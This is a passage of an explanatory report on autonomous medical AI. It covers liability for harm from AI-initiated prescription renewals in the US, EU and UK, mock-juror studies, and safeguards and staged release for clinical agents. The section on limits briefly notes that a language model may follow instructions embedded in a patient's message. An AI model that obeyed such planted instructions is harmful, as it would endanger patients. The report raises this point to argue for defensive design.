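Britain kept a similar data protection rule for health data when it relaxed the general one in 2025. Its device rules date from 2002 and are looser than the EU's. They place much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The regulator, the MHRA, has planned stricter classes for some software and runs the AI Airlock programme to test how AI devices should be regulated. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at a conference in Boston in October 2026, American and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

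English practices can already leave triage to software, as Smart Triage shows, but British law reserves prescribing for doctors and other listed professionals. A company copying the later phases of Doctronic's pilot in Britain would need either a change in the law or a professional willing to take responsibility for prescriptions they hadn't individually reviewed.

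## Who is liable when AI acts and a patient is harmed?

An American patient harmed by software that acted alone can sue a clinician, the hospital or the developer. Each claim requires proof of something that may not exist, such as carelessness by a doctor or a defect in the software, and courts have decided very few cases of this kind. The best claim is often against the hospital, for how it chose, set up and monitored the software. European patients will soon have a stronger claim against developers.

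Suppose a hospital lets software renew prescriptions, and a 68-year-old woman asks for more metformin, the diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys fail. A blood test at the same hospital a month earlier showed that her kidneys were failing, but nobody told her. The software has no connection to the laboratory's results. It asks whether she has kidney problems, she says no, and it sends a 90-day renewal to her pharmacy without any clinician checking it. Acid builds up in her blood, and she spends two weeks in intensive care. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $400,000. (The case and its figures are invented.)

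To recover that money she has to prove more than that the renewal was a mistake:

| Whom she sues | What she must prove, besides her injury and its cause | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clinician, for malpractice | The clinician was less careful than a reasonable colleague would have been | No clinician decided to renew the drug |
| The hospital, for its staff | An employee was negligent at work | The software is not an employee |
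| The hospital, for its own conduct | A reasonable hospital would have chosen, set up or monitored the software differently | There are few accepted standards |
| The developer, for a defective product | The software is a product, and its design or warnings were defective | Courts disagree about software, and defects can be hard to show |

### Claims against clinicians and the hospital

The doctor who first prescribed metformin did not know about the renewal. If the prescription carries another doctor's name, as in Utah's pilots, the patient could argue that this second doctor was careless to let their licence be used for prescriptions they never read. That argument is plausible but largely untested.

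Her best malpractice claim may be an ordinary one, without any AI involved, against the doctor who ordered the kidney test. That doctor should have acted on the result and told her about it. A jury could reasonably make the doctor pay, but the verdict would give the hospital little reason to fix the software, which would keep renewing metformin for other patients with failing kidneys.

A hospital normally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. That helps the patient if the doctor who overlooked the test is an employee, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. The rule doesn't cover harm from the software's decision unless an employee was negligent.

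Many states also hold hospitals liable for their own carelessness. In an early example, *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled in 1965 that a hospital owes its patients a duty of care separate from its doctors' duty. This claim suits AI-initiated decisions better than the others because the hospital itself decided to let the software renew metformin without access to kidney results that the hospital's own laboratory held. The patient's lawyers would ask who approved that, whether anyone had checked a sample of the renewals, and how much it would have cost to connect the software to the laboratory.

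She would still have to show that the hospital acted unreasonably. If it had connected the software to the laboratory, tested it on thousands of renewals and checked a sample every month, and the software still misread her result, the hospital might have done everything a careful hospital would do. It might then owe her nothing, even though she would be just as ill.

### Claims against the developer

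Product liability can make a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful, but courts first have to accept that software is a product. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* (2020) noted that courts had not traditionally treated software without hardware as one. That year, a federal appeals court ruled in *Rodgers v. Christie* that an algorithm New Jersey judges used in bail decisions was not a product under the state's law. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about an app's design proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot that a 14-year-old had used before dying by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed that ruling.

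In *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, Sreekumar and Horton list three grounds for a claim if the software is a product: a manufacturing defect, a design defect and a failure to warn. A manufacturing defect means one item differs from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle. This rarely applies to software because every customer gets the same copy.

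A design claim usually requires the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. This can be very hard with a learned model. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, explains that it is hard to establish what caused an error and whether anyone was negligent when nobody can see how the system reached its output. The same software may also give a different answer when an expert runs the case again. A developer can say that a system with a 1% error rate works as designed even when it makes an error.

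In the metformin case, the patient doesn't need to explain how the model works. The alternative design is a hard stop that blocks renewal when there is no recent kidney test, and any programmer could have added it. The model's opacity would matter much more if the software had received the kidney result and renewed the drug anyway.

The claim about warnings depends on what the developer told the hospital. Makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Lawyers call the doctor a learned intermediary. Crowell & Moring warned companies that they might lose this defence if their software bypassed the physician. Here no doctor stood between the software and the patient, so a sentence about kidney tests on page 60 of the hospital's manual should not be enough to meet the developer's duty.

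Even if the patient proves a defect, she must also show that the renewal more likely than not made her ill. Suppose that among 1,000 similar patients with failing kidneys, 20 would become this ill anyway and another ten do so because the software renewed their metformin. For each of the 30, the chance that the renewal caused the illness is one in three. The patient therefore loses unless something in her own case points to the drug, such as a very high level of it in her blood. All 30 could lose this way, even though the software harmed ten of them.

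### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law can preempt, or block, a patient's state-law suit against the maker of a medical device. In 1976 Congress barred states from setting device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that a state-law claim for damages can count as such a requirement. If the FDA has given a device premarket approval, a patient usually can't argue in court that a safer design was possible, but can still sue if the company broke FDA rules and state law provides a matching claim.

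Devices cleared through the 510(k) route get much less protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court reasoned that this route tests whether a device is similar to an older one, not whether it is safe. Sreekumar and Horton point out that some courts have still blocked claims about moderate-risk devices when the FDA had set specific requirements for that device type. A developer of insulin software might try this argument, though *Lohr* makes it difficult.

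Preemption would not protect the developer in the metformin case if the software ran under a state waiver without FDA approval. But autonomous functions may require premarket approval, so patients could have the fewest rights to sue over the devices that act most independently. That is acceptable only if the FDA's review is thorough and continues after updates.

### Who pays under the contract

The contract between the hospital and the developer can shift the cost between them without adding to the patient's compensation. Suppose the patient wins $400,000 from the hospital, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or $50,000. The hospital bears at least $350,000, even if the developer could have prevented the harm more easily. A clause requiring the hospital to indemnify the developer is harsher, because the hospital then pays even if the patient sues the developer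 and wins.

The AMA's new liability framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Some developers choose to accept liability, as Digital Diagnostics does for its eye-screening software.

Companies may also ask patients to give up legal claims, as Doctronic once did in its terms of service. American courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medicine. California's Supreme Court rejected one in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* in 1963, partly because a patient who needs treatment can't bargain over the terms. A waiver can still do harm if an injured patient decides not to call a lawyer because of it.

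### The Alabama heart-screening case

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court judgment available on Justia, is one of the few appellate decisions about health software and a patient's death. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father.

The clinic licensed a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise employees entered them into software that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise looked at Sampson's report, which listed the ultrasound measurements of his heart as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. Sampson's mother testified that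 a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later, and a private autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence and fraud, and the trial court ruled against her on everything without a trial. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld part of that ruling and reversed the rest:

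- **Negligence by HeartWise:** the claim failed.
- **Fraud by HeartWise:** the court revived the claim. The family had looked at the company's website, and a jury could conclude that it helped persuade Sampson to go. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false.
- **Negligence by the clinic and its doctors:** the court revived the claim on procedural grounds, because these defendants had never asked the trial court for judgment on it.
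- **Fraud by the clinic:** the claim failed, because Sampson saw the clinic's sign and brochures only after he had arrived.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer, HeartWise, wasn't held liable because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. The licence was only one of the court's reasons, and the article omits the revived fraud claim. The court accepted that a material mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. But the widow never alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly, used inaccurate protocols or designed the programme badly, and her experts didn't testify to any of that. One of them, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their fifties.

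The judgment therefore protects developers less than it first appears to. The metformin patient could allege a design flaw, which Sampson's widow did not, by pointing to the missing kidney check. A licence that reserves decisions for doctors would also be a less convincing defence if the software sent renewals to pharmacies by itself.

Another part of the judgment is worse for her. Most of the widow's negligence allegations concerned diagnosis and treatment, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute didn't apply to HeartWise. A developer could likewise argue that renewing a prescription is medical care and that only health care providers can be liable for doing it badly. If a court agreed, the developer could do a doctor's work without being liable for it as a doctor would be.

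HeartWise's software applied fixed protocols, so the case doesn't settle how courts will treat learned models. Courts also haven't settled who answers for prescribing software, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", as Mello told Marketplace. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, is more confident. Bettelheim quotes him as saying that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. *Sampson* gives that view little support in medicine, though it may be true of AI in general.

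### How mock jurors assign blame

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells imaging AI, reports that 50.0% held the radiologist liable when AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

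Telling the jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the radiologist had missed a bleed that the AI flagged, the share blaming the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8% after jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

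When and how often a radiologist reads a scan can also affect whether jurors find fault. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which AI had flagged the bleed but the radiologist still missed it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that a second reading may not help when the AI also misses the problem.

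Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used a case about treatment. A cancer patient was harmed by her chemotherapy dose after a physician had accepted or rejected the advice of the hospital's AI. The 1,202 Americans in the analysis rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| The AI recommended | Physician accepted | Physician rejected |
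| --- | --- | --- |
| The standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| A non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

The jurors gave the lowest rating to physicians who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, they considered accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. German physicians, from whom German courts appoint their medical experts, gave broadly similar answers. The differences are modest, and even the lowest average is above the midpoint, so these jurors didn't regard any of the four decisions as plainly careless.

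The experiments suggest that a doctor who wrongly disagrees with AI faces more legal risk than one who wrongly agrees with it. That is a bad incentive for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. If the hospital had assigned a doctor to check metformin renewals, approving them would often have been the legally safer choice.

A human made the final decision in all of these experiments, so none of them tests the metformin case. Error rates might even have the opposite effect in that case, because a high rate that justifies a radiologist's doubts about the software would look very bad for a hospital that let the same software act alone.

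### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under the AMA's proposal, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

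In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. For example, a physician may be unable to tell that a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results. The AMA has also told the federal government that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

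For a renewal that no physician saw, this protection seems right. It is harder to defend when a physician had the kidney result on the screen and approved the renewal anyway. "Used as intended" would need to include reading what the software displayed, or the law would shield careless review. Physicians' views also differ. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility for AI's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

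Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because a hospital may be unable to find flaws in software it can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If both sides had gotten what they wanted, perhaps nobody would have noticed the metformin renewals. Only the hospital knows its patients' kidney results, while the developer can compare errors across all its customers.

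The most advanced AI companies and the health systems are also in "a standoff" over who will control agents and be responsible for them, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Anderson said that health care providers are currently the liable party in most states, and that hospitals worry about agents acting outside protected systems and exposing patients' data. He also said that Utah was considering shared liability. Tanner's article quotes nobody from the AI companies, so their side is less clear.

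Each party's liability ought to match its control over the AI. If the AI company can change the model and the hospital can't refuse the change, holding the hospital liable would make it pay for decisions it had no power over. If the hospital insists on choosing the agent's permissions, it has a weaker case for making the AI company pay when the hospital grants too many.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

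The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles the dispute over whether software is a product by defining it as one. It covers software however it is supplied, including over the internet, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which was written with physical goods in mind.

In Europe, as *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains, a patient who sues a radiologist has to show harm, fault and a clear causal link. Under the new directive, the metformin patient wouldn't have to prove that the developer was at fault. She would have to prove that the software was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused her injury. Several rules make this easier:

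- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

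A developer can't use a contract to escape this liability, and it also answers for later updates under its control. European certification doesn't block claims the way American premarket approval can. The developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has abolished that defence. That defence wouldn't help here, since doctors have known about metformin's danger for decades.

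The directive mainly applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not to hospitals that only use the software. If the developer had built in the kidney check and the hospital had switched it off, the software might not be defective, and the patient would have to prove the hospital's fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

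British law is closer to the old European position. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective "goods", which probably doesn't include software that a hospital downloads or uses online. The Law Commission of England and Wales took on a review of the Act in 2025. Until the law changes, the patient would mainly have to rely on a negligence claim.

Suing an NHS hospital is simpler in that the patient doesn't need to work out which employee has insurance. The hospital is legally responsible for its staff, and a state scheme pays the compensation. Britain limits who may prescribe, so a prescription renewed by AI without a professional would probably be unlawful. If someone had signed the renewal without reading it, they would be the obvious person to blame.

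### Is there always someone to blame?

Malpractice and negligence claims depend on someone having behaved badly, but some philosophers doubt that there is always such a person. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a learning machine can't fully predict its behaviour, and its users can't control it from moment to moment. If the machine does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

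The argument doesn't work for the metformin case. Anyone who knew that the software had no access to kidney results could foresee that it would eventually renew metformin for somebody with failing kidneys, even though nobody foresaw this particular renewal. Similarly, we blame a landlord who ignores a rotten staircase, whether or not the landlord knew which tenant would fall.

Matthias's argument is stronger if we change the facts. Suppose the laboratory was connected, the hospital was monitoring the software closely, and the software had handled 100,000 renewals correctly before it misread one kidney result for reasons no expert can reconstruct. Nobody may have been careless. John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap" in such cases, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

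Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because we can hold people responsible in other ways when they don't deserve punishment, such as by demanding an explanation or a change of practice. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a gap would be so bad if one existed. People already suffer accidents for which nobody is to blame, such as an unforeseeable reaction to a new drug.

Both replies are persuasive about blame, but the patient also has $400,000 in losses. If Matthias is right, compensation based on fault will leave some patients with nothing. Someone may still owe them compensation even when nobody is at fault, because the law has long made companies pay for defective products without requiring proof that anyone behaved badly.

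### Which rule would help the patient?

The AMA's framework puts responsibility on whoever is best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and prevent harm. Legal economists have favoured a similar rule since Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose the developer could have added the kidney check for all 50 customers for $10,000, while connecting the laboratory would have cost each hospital $20,000, or $1 million in total. The developer should pay. But if the developer had offered the check and the hospital had declined it, the hospital should pay.

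The rule gives sensible answers only once somebody has established these facts, and the patient is badly placed to do that. The hospital and the developer would each call an expert who blamed the other. If she sued only one, it might win by arguing that the other was responsible.

A strict liability law could make the hospital pay whenever an AI-initiated decision harms a patient, without proof of negligence. The patient would know whom to sue, and the organisation that chose to remove the clinician from the decision would pay first. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the developer. The patient would still have to prove that the decision caused the harm.

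A serious objection is that this could discourage hospitals from using software that is safer than doctors. Suppose doctors harm ten patients per million renewals, three of them through negligence, while the software harms five. The hospital would pay three claims if it used doctors and five if it used the software, even though the software harms half as many people. At $400,000 per claim, the two extra claims would add only 80 cents per renewal, which is less than the cost of a minute of a doctor's time. For renewals, then, the savings on labour should outweigh the penalty. The objection is stronger for decisions that often end in injury even when made well, such as how to treat a stroke.

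Strict liability could instead fall on the developer, as it does in the EU. The developer can fix a design for every customer, but hospitals would then have less reason to configure the software carefully. It seems better to let the patient claim against either the developer or the hospital, and to stop a developer with more bargaining power from using its contract with the hospital to avoid its share of the liability.

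**Compulsory insurance.** Many developers are start-ups that couldn't pay a large claim. Insurance solves that problem but doesn't decide who is liable, so it has to be combined with one of the other rules. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does this for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the victim first and then claims against whoever was at fault. Under a similar arrangement, the metformin patient would be paid before anyone settled who was at fault.

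Insurers would find it difficult to price this risk. If the software harms five patients per million renewals, claims cost $2 per renewal. If it harms ten, they cost $4, which is Doctronic's entire fee. Showing that the true rate is below ten per million would take about 300,000 renewals without such an injury, and no new product has that record. Insurers also prefer independent losses, but a bad update could injure hundreds of patients in the same week. The first policies will probably be expensive, have low limits, or exclude the riskiest drugs.

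**A no-fault fund.** Some countries compensate injured patients regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand's public accident scheme covers injuries from medical treatment, and Sweden's patient insurance pays for many avoidable ones. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A levy on AI renewals could finance a similar fund. The 30 patients each have a one-in-three chance that the renewal made them ill, so the fund could pay each of them a third of their losses, and the total would match the harm the software did.

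A fund would weaken the incentive to prevent harm unless companies with worse records paid a higher levy. Without lawsuits, fewer documents about what went wrong might become public, so the fund would also need the power to investigate and publish its findings. If the fund covered only AI injuries, a patient harmed when a doctor renewed their metformin would have to go to court, while a patient harmed when AI renewed it would be paid automatically. New Zealand avoids this disparity because its scheme covers treatment injuries whether or not software made the decision.

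## How can autonomy be limited, tested and widened in steps?

The metformin patient gets compensation only after she is injured. A hospital can prevent many such injuries by limiting what the software may do and loosening those limits only after it has handled enough cases safely. A pilot of a few hundred cases can rule out frequent harm but not rare harm, so the limits have to protect patients even when the software is wrong.

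### Eight limits and the failures they prevent

A list of permitted actions keeps the software from doing things nobody considered when they approved it. Suppose a clinic wants an agent to order overdue HbA1c tests. If the agent's account in the record system can create only that kind of order, a misread note might lead to an unnecessary blood test but not to a drug order. Writing "only order HbA1c tests" in the agent's instructions is a much weaker safeguard, because a language model may misread them or follow others in a patient's message.

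Hard stops block actions that are on the permitted list but dangerous for a particular patient. The kidney check for metformin, for example, should run in a program outside the model, so that it works whatever the model outputs. The program should refuse a renewal if there is no kidney test result, or the check will not protect patients when the connection to the laboratory fails. A hard stop is easy to test because it does the same thing every time, but it covers only the dangers someone has thought of.

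Escalation sends unusual cases to a doctor instead of letting the software guess. Chatbots can be wrong with high confidence, so the clinic should also use triggers that anyone can check, such as two records that list different doses. If the software escalates 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, and each escalated case takes a doctor five minutes, a clinic that gets 1,000 requests a week needs about 23 hours of a doctor's time a week.

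When one step could do most of the harm, a fixed protocol can handle that step instead of the language model. In UpDoc, a language model talks to the patient, but the insulin dose is calculated with the clinician's rule. This division of tasks may explain a disagreement over whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI. Innolitics counts UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language-model function, while a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

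Delaying an action gives people time to stop it. The hospital could hold each renewal until noon the next day and notify both the patient and the doctor who ordered the latest blood tests. The metformin patient didn't know about her kidneys, but that doctor might have. Without these notices, the delay would only make patients wait. Anyone about to run out of tablets would need a quicker route to a doctor.

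A cap on volume limits how many patients are affected when the software repeats a mistake. A clinic that usually orders 40 HbA1c tests a night could set the cap at 60. If an update changed how the software read dates and made 3,000 patients look overdue, the software would place 60 orders and stop until someone investigated. A second cap, on orders per patient, would prevent repeated tests for the same person.

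Logs can keep an error from happening again, though they can't stop the first one. They should record what information the software had, which version was running, what it did and whom it notified. The software must not be able to edit them.

Finally, staff need a way to switch the software off and do the work themselves. If it renews 300 prescriptions a day and a doctor needs two minutes for each, switching it off gives doctors ten more hours of work a day. A hospital that hasn't planned for this will hesitate to use the switch. Hospitals can practise by turning the software off for a day every few months, and they should decide in advance what happens to actions the software has queued but not yet carried out.

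### Five stages of release

| Stage | What the software does | What the hospital can learn | What it can't learn yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective testing | Decides old cases | Which patients and tasks it gets wrong | How it copes with late or missing data |
| Shadow deployment | Decides live cases, but nobody sees or acts on the output | Whether it works with the hospital's current data | How staff and patients respond to it |
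| Prior review | Drafts each action for a clinician's approval | How often clinicians disagree with it | What happens without their approval |
| Retrospective review | Acts, and a clinician checks every case afterwards | Whether its actions work out in practice | How often it causes rare or slow harm |
| Sampling | Acts, and a clinician checks some cases | Whether its performance is changing | Most of its individual errors |

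Decisions become AI-initiated at the fourth stage. Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers the last three.

Shadow deployment works well for software that reads a scan or a record. It is harder to use with an agent that interviews patients, because patients will notice its questions. Trained actors can play the patients instead, but they won't exactly reproduce real patients' memory lapses, such as forgetting the names of their drugs.

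Retrospective review protects the patient concerned only if the reviewer checks the decision while it can still be overridden. If a patient starts taking a renewed prescription on Monday and the reviewer checks the renewal on Friday, the review mainly helps later patients.

Sampling is better for measuring errors than for catching them. If the software makes ten errors in a month and a doctor checks a random 5% of that month's cases, there is a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the errors.

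### What 250 cases without harm can prove

If each case causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmed patients it allows per 100,000 cases |
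| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit on the harm rate, so software with 250 cases without harm may be perfectly safe. But a state that let it renew 100,000 prescriptions on that evidence alone couldn't rule out harming 1,200 people. If one harm occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

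The numbers are much worse for rare drugs and small groups of patients. Utah now requires 250 cases for each group of drugs, but if a group contains 12 equally common drugs, each has only about 21 cases. Even if all 21 go well, the harm rate for that drug could be as high as 13%. If 2% of patients have failing kidneys, 250 renewals include about five of them, and five successes leave an upper bound of 45%. (With so few cases, 3/n is too rough, so these two figures use the full formula.)

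Even these bounds may be too optimistic:

- During prior review, doctors stop some harmful actions, so the lack of harm is partly their doing. The hospital should count errors in the software's drafts before anyone corrects them.
- If reviewers notice only 30% of errors, 250 cases without a noticed error count as about 75, and the bound rises from 1.2% to 4%.
- Harm from an unsuitable drug may take months to appear, long after the hospital has counted the case as a success.
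- A new version of the model may make new mistakes. A clinic that handles 250 cases a month and gets an update every month never has more than 250 cases on one version.

A hospital can get useful evidence about rare dangers without waiting for 30,000 patients. It could collect 600 old records of patients with failing kidneys and test whether the software wrongly renews metformin for any of them. If it makes no errors, its error rate for such patients is below 0.5%. Such patients account for 2% of requests, so this error would affect fewer than one in 10,000 requests. This method works only for dangers that someone has thought to test, and only if the old records resemble new cases.

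Hospitals can find unexpected dangers faster by pooling their results. If 120 clinics each handle 250 cases, they have 30,000 cases between them, but they can pool the results only if they all run the same version of the AI with similar settings and report harm in the same way. The developer is in the best position to organise the pooling.

### When to move forward and when to move back

The hospital should write its criteria before the pilot starts, because after a few quiet months the staff, the managers and the vendor may all want to move on. It could require the following before the software moves to the next stage:

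- The upper bound on the error rate is below the break-even point for this task.
- Nobody has suffered serious harm from the software's actions.
- Every drug and patient group that moves forward has enough cases of its own, and the others stay at the current stage.
- Reviewers have caught most of the planted errors, so a low error count means something.
- Staff have handled escalated cases on time and have practised working without the software.

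Reducing autonomy should need much less evidence than widening it. One serious injury that the software may have caused is enough reason to return to prior review while someone investigates. A new model version, a broken data connection or a shortage of people to take escalated cases is also enough. An update that passes the retrospective tests again might need only a short period of prior review.

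For ordinary errors, the hospital needs a numerical trigger. Suppose it accepted the software at an error rate of 0.5% and reviews all 1,000 renewals each month, so it expects five errors a month. If the trigger is ten errors, there would be a false alarm in about 3% of months, or once every two and a half years, even if the error rate stayed the same. If the error rate tripled, there would be a 93% chance of reaching the trigger in the first month.

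With a 10% sample, the hospital would review only 100 renewals and expect an error every two months. A trigger of three errors in a month would rarely go off by chance, but would have only a 19% chance per month of detecting a tripled error rate. More likely than not, the problem would go unnoticed for three months. A hospital that moves to sampling therefore saves labour partly by accepting that it will detect problems later.

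### How the FDA might test these systems

The FDA's discussion paper describes a similar sequence for generative AI devices. The agency is considering a two-part competency test, followed by monitoring after release.

In the first part, benchmarking, developers run large numbers of tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that they might have to test, depending on the device's use and risk. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's permitted scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions and adjusting doses for weight or kidney function. Two concern whether the device answers consistently when someone rewords a question and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. The tenth is whether it refuses too many reasonable requests.

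The tenth element applies only to agents and covers whether an agent plans within its safety limits, detects when a tool fails and stops for a human before doing something irreversible. Detecting failures is important because an agent that doesn't detect that a test order failed won't look for another way to get the test.

The second part, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, could take five forms, in order of increasing rigour: tests on real patients' past data, shadow deployment, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study, possibly randomised. Not every device would need a prospective study. When there is no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It might also accept another language model as the judge, if that model is independent of the developer.

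The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would rather see devices tested on the specific tasks they will perform than on general competency. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment provides enough evidence. The Chamber is right that a good overall score could hide a failure in the one skill a workflow depends on. But an agent that accepts open-ended requests will also be given tasks nobody specified, so it needs tests of how it behaves at the limits of its role. Lenz raises the more basic problem that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary.

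After release, the developer could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases and look for declining performance. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to detect a supplier's changes to the underlying model. The FDA is considering a confidential file in which model suppliers could voluntarily describe their models and commit to announcing updates. For changes the device maker plans itself, Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from an entry in the maker's quality records to prior FDA authorisation.

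### Should the FDA accept more uncertainty before release?

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted. It also points out that the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper studies, but the 3/n rule supports part of its argument. Few developers can study 30,000 patients before release, so the rarest harms will usually appear only afterwards.

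The Coalition for Health AI instead urged the FDA in November 2026 to both keep rigorous review before release and strengthen surveillance, according to Targeted News Service. Lenz thinks the proposed controls after release may require new legal authority. He also reports that the FDA has been reluctant to relax review before release in return for stronger controls afterward, even though its guidance allows this for some devices.

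Monitoring also finds harm only after patients have suffered it. Suppose a device seriously harms one patient in 1,000, and a company releases it to 10,000 patients a week. If monitoring takes four weeks to reveal the problem, about 40 patients will be harmed. A study of 3,000 patients before release would harm about three, and would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these injuries. The company could get similar protection by limiting the initial release to 3,000 patients and following them just as closely. Relying more on monitoring and less on study before release therefore seems acceptable if the FDA also limits how quickly a company can expand and the harm appears quickly. It is a bad choice for a device that might miss slow-growing cancers, because that harm takes longer to appear.

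The FDA's small TEMPO pilot already exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale in return for collecting data from real patients, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

The trade also depends on somebody doing the monitoring. The FDA has asked how to divide the work, and hospitals want developers and vendors to do it. The American Hospital Association asked the agency for risk-based standards for how these companies measure their devices after deployment (AHA, 2025). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". A lawyer quoted in the same article expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies' own updates. If it does, it should at least check a sample of them against hospitals'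 records.

ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, wants the FDA to compare devices with the care patients would realistically get otherwise (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). That comparison is a good argument for authorising a device in a county without specialists, but a poor one for using it in a city hospital where a specialist is free that afternoon.

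### ADVOCATE: a heart-failure agent and its supervisor

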